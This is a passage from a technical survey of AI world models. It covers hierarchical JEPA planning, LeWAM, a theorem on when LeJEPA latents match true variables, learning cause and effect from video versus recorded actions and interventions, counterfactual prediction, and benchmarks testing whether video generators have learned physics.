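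More abstract latents make planning easier because the distances between them are more useful. At level 1, the distance to the goal was almost the same everywhere except close by, so the planner had little to guide it. At higher levels, the distance fell smoothly along the corridors. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as a version with several time scales but only one kind of latent. Yet when the three-level model measured distance in a higher-level latent without using subgoals, it succeeded only about 22 percent of the time. With subgoals it reached 73 percent, so most of the improvement needed both the abstract latents and the subgoals.

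Results were worse on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. Models with two levels did at least as well as those with one, but three-level models did badly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A three-level model needs long clips, and Push-T's recordings are short, so it could use only 58 percent of the transitions available to LeWM. The version with a single kind of latent also got worse at three levels, which supports this explanation. In both manipulation tasks, fast and slow movements differed too little for the higher levels to discard much.

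The researchers also trained H-JEPA on the DROID recordings but never ran it on a real robot. Instead, they measured how closely the planned path of the robot's hand followed the path a human operator had taken. A plan that didn't move the arm scored 0 percent, and a perfect match scored 100 percent. H-JEPA scored higher than the single-level model and used less computation. But matching an operator's recorded path is much easier than picking up an object, because a path that is a centimetre off can score very well and still miss the object.

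The wallpaper problem also occurred in practice on DROID, where rooms, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. Differences between recordings accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the latents. Even with SIGReg, LeWM encoded the room but not the robot, and scored zero. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding an inverse dynamics model, which can infer the action only if the latents show where the arm is.

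*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness in H-JEPA's planner. In one Push-T test, the planner's search found plans with a much lower predicted distance to the goal than those of a learned planner (16.9 against 73.7), but succeeded less often (42 percent against 48). The search had probably exploited errors in the world model, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in its learned simulation of *Doom*. The search also took up to 97.7 percent of the running time. Li and colleagues trained networks to propose plans directly, partly by imitating recorded behaviour, and left H-JEPA to choose among them. This made long tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster and raised success by up to 33 percentage points.

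### LeWAM

V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA learn to predict first and have to search for actions afterwards. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained a policy together with the encoder and predictor. The model is tiny, with about 17 million parameters, and its loss has three parts:

Loss = Loss(next latent) + Loss(actions) + λ SIGReg

The second part applies flow matching, which Cosmos 3 uses for video, to recorded actions. LeWAM can therefore push a cup from either the left or the right, instead of averaging the two into a push that misses.

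LeWAM's policy proposes several sequences of actions, and its predictor estimates the latent each would produce. The planner then adjusts the actions to bring the predicted latent closer to the goal. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for LeWM. In a speed test on four of those tasks, LeWAM made 52.5 plans a second and LeWM made 1.6.

Much of this improvement may come from the policy, which succeeded 86.7 percent of the time on four tasks without any planning. LeWM had learned from the same recordings, but it learned only to predict the effects of actions, so it had to search for useful ones.

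Learning actions also helped prevent collapse. When Fu and colleagues removed SIGReg from LeWM, a linear formula could not recover anything about the objects in Push-T from its latents. Without SIGReg, LeWAM's latents still encoded the objects' positions and angles fairly accurately, because choosing actions required that information. However, removing SIGReg reduced LeWAM's planning success rate on Push-T by 25 percentage points.

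On real robots, LeWAM performed about as well as existing methods. In 90 attempts per method, 30 at each of three tasks, it succeeded 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 28.9 percent for π0.5, a much larger vision-language-action model. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be chance. The robots also used LeWAM's policy directly, without planning, so the test shows that a model trained to predict can also control a robot decently, but not that its predictions help a real robot choose its actions.

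### When a latent matches the world

A robot that plans by measuring distances between latents needs those distances to correspond to distances in the world. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA guarantees this under certain conditions.

Let s be a list of N true variables, such as the angles of an arm's joints. A camera turns them into an image in some complicated way, and the encoder turns the image into a latent. Call the combined result h(s), and give the latent N numbers too. The theorem assumes that the variables are independent, that each follows a bell curve with variance 1, and that they change between two images according to

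s' = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much stays the same. LeJEPA minimizes E[ ‖h(s') − h(s)‖² ] while keeping h(s) an isotropic Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss is at its minimum only when

h(s) = Qs

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The latent might mix two joint angles, but every distance is correct, so the shortest route between two latents is also the shortest in the true variables.

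The proof relies on the fact that curved functions are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a joint's angle has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. Its square has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and a pure cubic term 0.9³, or about 0.73. In general, each number in the latent splits into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. Its correlation with its next value is then

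w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

The correlation equals ρ only if the linear part accounts for all of the latents' spread. Since that spread is fixed, minimizing the loss maximizes the correlation, so training favours the undistorted variables.

A latent trained with SIGReg can copy a variable without distortion only if the variable is Gaussian, because SIGReg requires the latent's values to follow a bell curve. Suppose a cup drifts randomly along a track between stops at −1 and 1, and is equally likely to be anywhere on it. A latent that copied the cup's position would also be evenly spread, so to satisfy SIGReg, the latent has to stretch some parts of the track and squeeze others.

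Requiring only the right variance would still distort the cup's position x. The most predictable function of x would then be sin(πx/2), which changes by 0.71 between the middle of the track and halfway to the end, but by only 0.29 from there to the end. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among the worlds they consider, a Gaussian is the only distribution that avoids such distortion. They checked the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard background results.

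They then tested the theorem on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear function of the true angles explained 95 percent of the variation in the latents. When the images came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets, a linear function never explained more than 50 percent. Straight lines between these latents also corresponded to longer, curved routes for the arm.

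With the goal-directed data, the latents still held some information about the joint angles. When images were eight frames apart, a linear formula in the other direction, from latents to angles, explained about 80 percent of the variation in each joint. The data broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, since one joint moved faster than the other and the angles did not follow bell curves. The experiment doesn't show which broken assumption made the results worse.

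Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. Internet video fits this recommendation poorly because the people in it mostly move with a purpose. For example, a hand that reaches for a cup nearly always ends up at the cup. The theorem also covers only the encoder, so a model has to learn separately what each action does.

### The case for reconstruction

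*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees with LeCun that perfect pixels should not be the goal, but argues that trying to reconstruct an image is a good way to find out what a latent has lost. If the decoder draws an empty cup when the real one was full, the latent probably doesn't record the coffee. Comparing two latents can miss this loss, because the error between them can be low even when both omit the coffee.

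A person looking at the picture may notice that the coffee is missing, but an average score may not show it. In the earlier example, the leaves added 164 to the squared error, while losing a 20-pixel glint on the coffee would add only about 5. A reconstruction score therefore has the same bias towards leaves that LeCun objects to.

JEPA researchers already use pictures to inspect latents. Zhang and colleagues trained decoders on H-JEPA's latents after the encoder had been trained, so the decoders had no influence on what the encoder kept. The decoded pictures showed that the ant's legs became less distinct at higher levels. This answers the Shanghai team's point about inspection without requiring the model to learn to reproduce details such as leaves.

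Reconstruction may also improve the latents themselves. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) compared latent prediction with reconstruction on a simple artificial system with known variables and added noise. Latent prediction worked well with little adjustment, while reconstruction could waste capacity on the noise. But with suitable limits on the model, reconstruction helped it represent the system's real variables more sharply, so the paper concludes that dismissing reconstruction is premature.

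Reconstruction might force the latent to record that a cup has tipped over, for example, since a decoder cannot draw the fallen cup correctly without that information. The Shanghai team thinks only testing can show how much reconstruction matters. The robot trials of V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos don't answer this question, because the two models also differed in size, in training data and in how many actions they could try.

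## Can a model learn cause and effect from video, or must it act?

Video generators and JEPAs both learn by predicting what comes next in a recording. In *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, Cameron (2025) calls this task "inherently causal" because video shows how the world changes over time. Cameron was writing for Odyssey, a company that builds world models, and expects such models to learn cause and effect on an unprecedented scale.

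Engineers call a video model "causal" in a technical sense if it predicts each frame only from earlier ones. But one event can follow another without being caused by it. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a model trained on videos of barometers could learn to predict storms. It might also predict that pushing the needle down will bring rain. To avoid that mistake, the model needs some evidence of what happens when the needle moves for a reason unrelated to the weather.

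### Seeing and doing

Let A be an action and Y an outcome. P(Y | A) is how often Y follows when someone chooses A. P(Y | do(A)) is how often Y would follow if A were set regardless of the circumstances, for example by a coin toss. Setting an action this way is called an *intervention*.

Suppose a person controls a robot gripper remotely and can feel whether the grip is aligned with the object, but the camera cannot see this. An aligned grip lifts the object 95 percent of the time and a misaligned one 5 percent. The operator usually waits for the right feel, so the grip is aligned in 98 percent of the recorded closings. A robot that learns from the camera images can't feel anything, and its grip is aligned only half the time when it closes. In 1,000 closings each, they would get:

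| | Lifts with aligned grip | Lifts with misaligned grip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 931 of 980 | 1 of 20 | 932 |
| Robot | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 500 |

In symbols, with u for the hidden alignment:

P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, u) × P(u | A) = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.93

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, u) × P(u) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.50

Both lines use the same physics, but the first weights alignment by how often it occurs when the operator decides to close, and the second by how often it occurs overall. A model that had learned the recordings perfectly would predict 93 percent success, so a planner using it would calculate little benefit from spending time aligning the grip. More recordings of the same kind would raise the model's confidence in that prediction without correcting the error.

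This difference is easy to overlook when a model takes actions as input. *World Models: Computing the Uncomputable* (2026), an essay co-written by Pim de Witte, chief executive of the AI company General Intuition, describes predicting the next state from the current state and action as prediction "based on intervention". That description would be wrong for the gripper recordings.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that the two probabilities are equal when the recorded history contains everything the operator used to choose the action, apart from chance. If a touch sensor had logged the alignment, the model could have learned the 95 and 5 percent separately. Choosing actions at random also works. If the operator had tossed a coin to decide whether to close the gripper, the grip would have been aligned half the time, and the recordings would show 50 percent. This is the right average,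 but the robot would still need the sensor to tell a good grip from a bad one.

Either way, the recordings must include the actions the model will later have to judge. If the operator never closes a misaligned gripper, the recordings won't show what happens when a robot does.

Information missing from the recording causes no error here if the operator lacks it too. An operator who couldn't feel the alignment would close on a misaligned grip as often as the robot, so the camera recordings would give the right figure. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) also says that errors can arise when operators perceive more than the recording contains. This extra perception is probably common in robot data, since a person in the room can look at an object from an angle that no camera covers.

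A model can therefore learn cause and effect from someone else's actions without acting itself, as long as the recordings include what that person knew or the person acted partly at random.

### From passive video to paired experiments

Different kinds of training data satisfy these conditions to different degrees. The ranking below is approximate, and runs from the weakest evidence about cause and effect to the strongest:

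| Feedback | What the model learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive video | What usually follows what | No record of anyone's actions |
| Latent actions | Codes inferred from changes in the video | A code may describe a result instead of an action |
| Recorded actions | Button presses, steering or motor commands | The person may have known more than the recording contains |
| Trial and error | The agent's own choices and their results | Slow, and the agent may never try some actions |
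| Paired experiments | Two actions from the same starting point | Rarely possible outside a simulator |

Passive video alone cannot show what each action does, as the recordings of cup pushes illustrated. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states that a developer can overcome this limit only by adding interventions or assumptions about how the world works. The rest of the table lists ways to add them.

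### Inferring the actions

Some researchers try to recover the missing actions from the video itself, by having the model infer "latent actions". Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used latent actions to train the first Genie on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the buttons players pressed.

An encoder E looks at the frames x up to the present and also at the next frame. Its output is then replaced by the nearest of eight learned codes:

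a_t = the code nearest to E(x_1, …, x_t, x_(t+1))

A decoder D has to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and that code:

x̂_(t+1) = D(x_1, …, x_t, a_t)

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codes to bring the predicted frame closer to the real one. The encoder picks one of eight codes, which carries only three bits of information, while an uncompressed colour frame at Genie's resolution of 160 by 90 pixels contains about 350,000 bits. The code therefore can't hold the whole frame. It improves the prediction most when it encodes the change that can't be predicted from the earlier frames, which in a platform game is often the player's movement.

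A larger network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict compressed frames from earlier ones and these codes. During play, the player picks one of the eight codes directly, so Genie no longer needs the encoder. The player doesn't know at first what each code does, but its effect stays the same from scene to scene. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller.

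The codes were also useful to an agent. The encoder assigned codes to videos of expert play in CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in its training data, and a policy learned to predict them. Matching the codes to real buttons took only 200 expert samples with known actions. The policy then solved as many levels as one trained only on the experts' true actions.

Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, applied the idea to robots. Their method, LAPA, has three stages:

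1. An encoder compares a frame with a later one and describes the change using four codes, each from a set of eight, which allows 4,096 combinations. A decoder reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the codes.
2. The encoder labels every video. A model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on images and text, learns to predict the codes from the current image and a written instruction.
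3. The researchers replace the model's output layer and train it on a small set of robot recordings with real actions. For the tests on a physical arm, they used 150 recordings per task.

The arm had to put objects in a sink, cover them with a towel and knock them over. LAPA scored 50.1 percent on average, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. OpenVLA, which was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations with action labels, scored 43.9 percent. When LAPA's first two stages used only 220,000 videos of people handling objects, it scored 34.0 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for the same model without either stage. Each score comes from 54 attempts, so the lead over OpenVLA may be partly luck.

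Pre-training with true action labels still worked better in a simulated block-pushing test. After pre-training on real robot videos, LAPA succeeded in 33.6 percent of attempts with familiar objects, while the same network pre-trained with the real actions succeeded in 64.8 percent. On the physical arm, LAPA was also worse than OpenVLA at picking up objects. Although it reached them more often (83 percent against 67), it tended to close the gripper too early. Ye and colleagues suspect that 150 recordings contain too few grasps. Another possible reason is that the video does not show the cues an operator uses to decide when to close the gripper.

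Latent actions have a deeper problem because the encoder assigns each code using video that includes the result. Suppose a gripper closes in the same way in two videos, but it lifts the cup in one and the cup slips out in the other. The encoder may give the videos different codes, "lift" and "slip". The dynamics model would then predict success whenever it received the "lift" code, but a robot can choose only whether to close its gripper, not whether the cup slips.

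This matters less in a platform game, where the jump button nearly always produces a jump. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Genie's codes as abstract factors that influence the scene and does not equate them with physical actions. Ye and colleagues also found codes that represented camera movement in videos of people, so a code may reflect something other than the person's hand movements.

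Researchers have kept trying to improve the codes. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) had already recovered much of the structure of video game controls from video alone. *ReLAP* (2026) trains codes to remain useful over a sequence of predictions in which the model's earlier outputs become its input. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes entirely from videos of people and keeps the encoder fixed while a policy trains on labelled robot demonstrations. These changes may improve the codes, but the encoder still infers each action's code from the action's result.

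### Recording the actions

General Intuition trains on records of what players pressed, so it does not have to infer their actions from video. The data come from its sister company Medal, whose app lets people save and share clips of their games. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track to receive 3 billion clips a year. According to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*, De Witte considers actions inferred from video insufficient and argues that recorded actions help a model separate its own effects from everything else happening in the scene.

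De Witte also argues that the data should transfer to robots. *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (PocketGamer.biz, 2026) quotes a post in which he says that people play games and operate robots with the same inputs and outputs, vision and a controller.

A game is also a fairly good setting for learning cause and effect, because the screen shows most of what the player sees. It doesn't show everything the player knows, such as what a teammate just said or what is behind a door the player opened ten minutes ago.

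The way players choose their clips may cause a larger error. Suppose a risky jump works 20 percent of the time, and players save half of their successes but only one failure in 20. Out of 1,000 jumps, they would save 100 successes and 40 failures, so the jump would appear to work 71 percent of the time in the saved clips. The model would learn the wrong probability even if the record of the buttons were perfect. General Intuition would need to correct for this or add unselected play.

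Where no such records exist, developers can sometimes read the actions from the video itself. *NitroGen*, a model that plays games, learned from 40,000 hours of public videos of more than 1,000 games, in which players had displayed their controller inputs on the screen. These labels show what the player pressed, so they avoid the confusion between "close" and "lift". But the players still chose their actions for reasons that the video may not show.

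Driving data also includes recorded actions, and it can mislead a model in a similar way. People brake hard mostly when they have noticed danger, so hard braking often comes just before a crash. A model whose cameras missed the danger could learn that braking makes crashes more likely.

### Trying things out

An agent that collects its own data largely avoids this problem, because it has no information beyond its own inputs. If the gripper robot closes based only on its camera image, about half its attempts will succeed, and a model trained on them will learn the correct success rate. Some random variation in the agent's choices also provides evidence about actions it would otherwise neglect. Without that variation, it can keep repeating old choices, like the agents in Sutton's maze that missed the new shortcut.

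The price is time and broken cups, since the robot must make every attempt for real.

A paired experiment gives the clearest evidence. The experimenter runs one trial with a gentle push, then returns to exactly the same starting state and runs another with a hard push. If everything else stays the same, any difference in the outcome must come from the push. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset of simulated worlds, distinguishes two versions of this experiment. An *action intervention* starts from the same state and changes the action. A *strict counterfactual* also requires the same outside influences as the first run, such as a particular gust of wind.

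A simulator can repeat a situation with only one thing changed by restoring a saved state and reusing the same random numbers. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) uses a simulator for a related test of models. It changes one part of a scene, reruns it and checks whether a model can pick the resulting future from a set of candidates. In a real kitchen, an experimenter can put a cup back in the same place but can't restore every drop of water on it.

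### What would have happened?

Suppose a robot pushes a cup gently and it slides 6 centimetres. A gentle push moves this kind of cup 8 centimetres on average, and a hard push 12. How far would the cup have gone with a hard push on this occasion? This is a *counterfactual* question, and researchers commonly answer it in three steps:

1. Infer what was unusual about the situation from what happened. Here, something reduced the slide by 2 centimetres.
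2. Intervene by replacing the gentle push with a hard one, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Predict the new result.

*Counterfactual World Models* does this with an ordinary world model and one line of arithmetic. Let y be the observed result, and μ(a) the model's average prediction for action a. The estimate for another action a' is:

ŷ(a') = y + μ(a') − μ(a)

For the cup, this gives 6 + 12 − 8 = 10 centimetres. That is correct if a slight slope shortened every slide by 2 centimetres. But if the cup was unusually heavy and every push moved it only three quarters of the normal distance, the right answer is 9 centimetres. The observed 6 centimetres fits both explanations, so the robot needs further knowledge to choose between them.

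Recordings of what happened cannot always show what would have happened under a different action, even with unlimited data. For example, a push from the left and a push from the right might each succeed half the time. In one world, both pushes would succeed on the same occasions. In another, the right push would succeed exactly when the left one would fail. Anyone who makes one push per occasion will record a 50 percent success rate for each side in both worlds. But after a failed push from the left, a push from the right would have failed in the first world and succeeded in the second. Both *Counterfactual World Models* and *WhatIf* prove general versions of this result.

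Many developers of driving world models present videos of alternative manoeuvres as counterfactual predictions, and Waymo has re-simulated recorded drives along different routes, according to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026). To answer whether braking earlier would have prevented a particular crash, a model must keep the other conditions of that crash the same, such as a patch of ice or a distracted driver in the other car. A video that changes those conditions doesn't answer the question, even if it looks realistic.

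The arithmetic above works well when the action and the hidden influence are separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current, and the time step is short. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that under these conditions the error, relative to the variation the hidden influence causes, shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the time step cuts this relative error to about a quarter.

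The method also did well in four simulated environments, with JEPA world models built on existing image encoders. The models' ordinary predictions explained 38 to 46 percent of the variation in the true counterfactual results. Adding the correction, without retraining, raised this to between 86 and 96 percent. In another test, a planner had to work out afterwards which action would have reached the goal. It found such an action in 35 to 69 percent of cases with the correction, compared with 14 to 23 percent for a planner that had the exact simulator but did not know what had happened.

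The correction can fail when a hidden influence scales the effect of the action, as with the heavy cup, or when objects come into contact. A small change in a finger's position can determine whether it touches the cup. This is a serious limitation for robots, since handling objects mostly involves making and breaking contact.

*WhatIf*, a November 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues, proposes a design for this harder case. In its example, a robot pushes a red block into a blue one. The model would first infer the blocks' masses and friction, and any chance disturbance, from how they moved. It would then build a graph for each possible action, showing which objects affect which and how strongly. In the graph for the original push, the gripper acts on the red block, which acts on the blue one. If the robot had grasped the red block instead, the link between the blocks might disappear, and the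 model would predict that the blue block stayed where it was.

The model uses the same inferred situation for every action, so it can estimate how often changing a plan would make things worse. In the example of pushing from the left or right, switching sides never does harm in the first world, but it turns a success into a failure half the time in the second. The planner rejects any change whose estimated risk of harm is too high. Sharing the situation also reduces the number of simulated runs needed to compare two plans. If their results have a correlation of 0.9, the planner needs about a tenth as many runs as it would with separately drawn situations.

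The weak point is how the model would learn which results belong together. Training includes a check in which the model predicts the result of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and tries to recover what really happened. But the world where left and right have opposite results would also pass this check, because reversing a result twice restores the original. The design therefore still depends on its assumptions about how objects interact, or on paired data from a simulator. Yang and colleagues propose simulator tests but report no results, so it is too early to know whether WhatIf works.

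### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must learn an approximate causal model of its environment if it has to cope with a large enough range of changes to that environment. Correlations could be enough for an agent that only worked in the conditions of its training data.

Suppose an agent uses the steam above a cup to guess whether the coffee is hot. In ordinary kitchens, steam is good evidence of heat. Then someone puts a humidifier beside the cup. An agent that knows heat causes steam, and not the reverse, will stop relying on the steam. An agent can't work out this response from the frequencies of steam and heat in the original kitchens alone, because they are compatible with either causal direction. If an agent responds well to every such change, its choices must contain information about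 the causal direction.

The proof extracts that information by finding where the agent's best choice switches as the experimenter varies a mixture of changes, such as the fraction of days on which the humidifier runs. Richens and colleagues later used a similar method to infer the success rate of a push from an agent's bets. If the agent makes the best choice under every change, the recovered causal model is exact, except in environments with very special probabilities. The model's error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of the best choices, as long as the shortfall is small.

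The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as guessing whether the coffee is hot, so it does not apply to a robot whose push moves the cup. It also assumes an agent that decides well under a very wide range of changes, which no current robot can do. The theorem shows that such an agent must have a causal model, but not how the agent could obtain one. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that training across many different domains may push an agent towards learning one.

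### Would varied video and a few labels be enough?

The Shanghai team's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* supports the more optimistic view of video. It argues that internet video implicitly contains much of the causal structure of the physical world, including how objects block one another from view and how one event leads to the next. The team also considers the internet the only source of physical data that is varied enough. It proposes starting with web video, filtering it, and finishing with a small set of recordings from real robots.

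Variety does help in the gripper example. If a fraction q of someone's closings are aligned, that person's success rate will be:

0.05 + 0.9q

An expert with a q of 0.98 succeeds 93 percent of the time, and a beginner with a q of 0.5 succeeds 50 percent. A model trained on video of many operators could learn that closing the gripper doesn't guarantee success and that some unseen factor affects the result, but it wouldn't have learned the robot's own q. It could learn a lot about that from 20 real attempts. If the robot's true success rate were 50 percent, it would succeed about 10 times, and 17 or more times in only about one in 800 such tests. A few attempts can therefore correct a large error, although the robot may need a separate correction for each task where people knew something that the video doesn't show.

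Several results are encouraging for this approach. Genie used 200 labelled samples, and V-JEPA 2 used only a small share of robot data. Dreamer 4, an agent trained on recordings of Minecraft, needed action labels for only a small part of its video. According to AlgeriaTech, General Intuition says that 8 minutes of real-world data were enough to adapt its model to a four-legged robot.

These figures can make the total amount of data sound smaller than it was. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), for example, tests a policy with action labels for 10 percent of its robot demonstrations, but its encoder had already been trained on the videos of all of them. This fairly tests whether the method works with few labels, but not how well it works for a robot or kitchen for which there is little video.

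Mapping codes to buttons is also easier than correcting for what an operator felt. A few labeled examples can show which code means "close the gripper". But unless the examples include enough failures, which skilled operators rarely provide, a model can't learn from them that closing often fails. The kind of data matters as well as the amount, as the LeJEPA test with goal-directed arm movements also suggested.

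If models had learned the causes of physical events from varied video, irrelevant changes to the picture should make little difference to their predictions. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tested this with computer-generated scenes of objects that fall off an edge, collide, or roll behind something and reappear. It changed one of four things at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the surroundings, the type of object or its appearance. Each video generator had to continue the scene from a description of the event and either one frame or a five-frame clip. Since the first frames rarely determine exactly what follows, *CRONOS* compared each continuation with three plausible ones and used the closest match.

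The best open model, MiniMax-H3, produced a successful video 36 percent of the time. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super succeeded 30 percent of the time with a five-frame clip and 19 percent with a single frame. Video quality varied considerably with the viewpoint, although moving a camera has no effect on how an object falls. The older Cosmos2.5 did worse at a larger size, with its five-frame success rate falling from 23 percent at 2 billion parameters to 14 percent at 14 billion.

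These results count against the idea that scale alone will produce causal understanding, but they understate what the models know, because a successful video must also keep its background stable and its objects' appearance constant. Cosmos3-Super scored 0.92 out of 1 for physical plausibility, and much of its failure came from changes in objects' appearance. Cosmos2.5 scored about 0.7 for plausibility, so newer training data and design may have helped even though greater size did not.

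CRONOS also never changes the action. Begiristain and colleagues use "counterfactual" to mean a different view or version of a scene, but a robot must predict what a different push would do. A model could pass every test in CRONOS and still predict that the gripper will work 93 percent of the time.

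## Have video-trained models learned physics?

Suppose a video generator shows the cup sliding off a table 80 centimetres high. The clip may look like real footage, down to the reflections, and still get the fall wrong. From that height, a cup lands after

t = √(2h / g) = √(2 × 0.8 / 9.8) ≈ 0.4 seconds

and many viewers would not notice if the generated cup took 0.6. Even a fall of exactly the right length could come from a network that has copied similar falls in its training videos and would get a fall from three metres wrong.

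"Learning physics" can mean that a model's videos look right, that they obey physical laws, or that the network has learned a rule that carries over to new cases. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* gives the example of a generator told to drop an apple from a branch. The apple might fly upwards or pop like a balloon, and the clip would still score well on standard measures of video quality. Even if the apple falls, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that the model may only be illustrating the instruction. The same can happen with PAN's typed actions.

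### Rules and nearest examples

To test whether a network learns a rule, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, controlled everything it saw. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simple two-dimensional animations, without text. Separate sets showed a ball crossing the screen at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball moving sideways while falling. The network received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speed in the generated frames.

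Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the results were nearly perfect. After training on 3 million videos of the constant-speed ball, a network with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012, of which the measuring method alone accounts for 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller network's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

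The mistakes suggest that the networks were copying the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one network only on clips of fast balls and their mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions. When they gave it a slow ball moving right, the generated ball sometimes turned round and moved left, presumably because a mirrored clip was the closest match. Another network was trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

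Networks did much better at recombining familiar things. In a second simulator, each video contained four of eight types of object, such as bars, jars and balls, which fell and hit one another. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67 percent of the network's test videos physically abnormal after it trained on six combinations, 18 percent after 30, and 10 percent after 60. The number of training videos grew along with the number of combinations, so this comparison can't fully separate variety from quantity, but Kang and colleagues think variety matters more.

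The study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, because its networks were tiny by 2026 standards and were trained only on cartoons. More videos of slow balls also could not have proved that fast balls obey the same law. People assume that they do, but the networks' predictions did not reflect that assumption. For a model trained on millions of hours of varied video, the practical question is how often a robot would meet a situation outside the range of that video.

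*PhysWeep* (2026) tried to find out whether publicly available video generators copy the nearest case in the same way. However, when it tested LTX-Video on a pendulum swinging at an unusual rate, only one of the 110 generated videos was good enough to measure.

A network can also predict very well without finding the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, where they trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits accurately. According to Newton, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

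F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training to output this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the underlying law. Kepler predicted orbits from the geometry of ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network seems to have found its own shortcuts. However, it worked with coordinates instead of video, and a test that involves further training measures which rules a network learns easily. Such a test can't rule out that a larger model, or one trained on more varied systems, would learn the right rule.

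### Generated videos and filmed experiments

Cartoons leave out most of what a camera captures, so Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 real experiments, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a model either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, usually with a description that does not reveal the outcome. It then compares the next five seconds the model generates with what really happened.

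Most of the score depends on where and when things move. If the real cup and the generated cup each pass over 100 pixels, and 50 of those pixels are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. Two real films of the same experiment had an average overlap of only 0.68, so the benchmark sets 100 at the level that a second real film would reach.

The best of the eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. A language model that can process video tried to pick the fake from each pair of real and generated videos, and was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50 percent. In a video by another of the generators, Runway Gen 3, each frame looks fine, but when someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it.

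Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but with eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated, although people often cite it as proof. Sora's results are better evidence that a realistic video can be physically wrong, but Sora often cut to another shot, and the benchmark heavily penalizes cuts and camera movement. The benchmark can also penalize a plausible outcome that differs from the filmed one, and it never measures a physical quantity such as momentum.

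Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found further flaws. Of the 198 test videos, 69 came with unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected these and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Get the Next Moment Right*, used the new version in November to test more recent models:

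| Model | From one image | From a three-second clip | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 36.4 | 42.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| LTX-2.5 | 25.4 | 44.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| CogVideoX-5B | 29.3 | not possible | Liu and colleagues |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Cosmos3-N | 29.1 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |
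| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 26.5 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |

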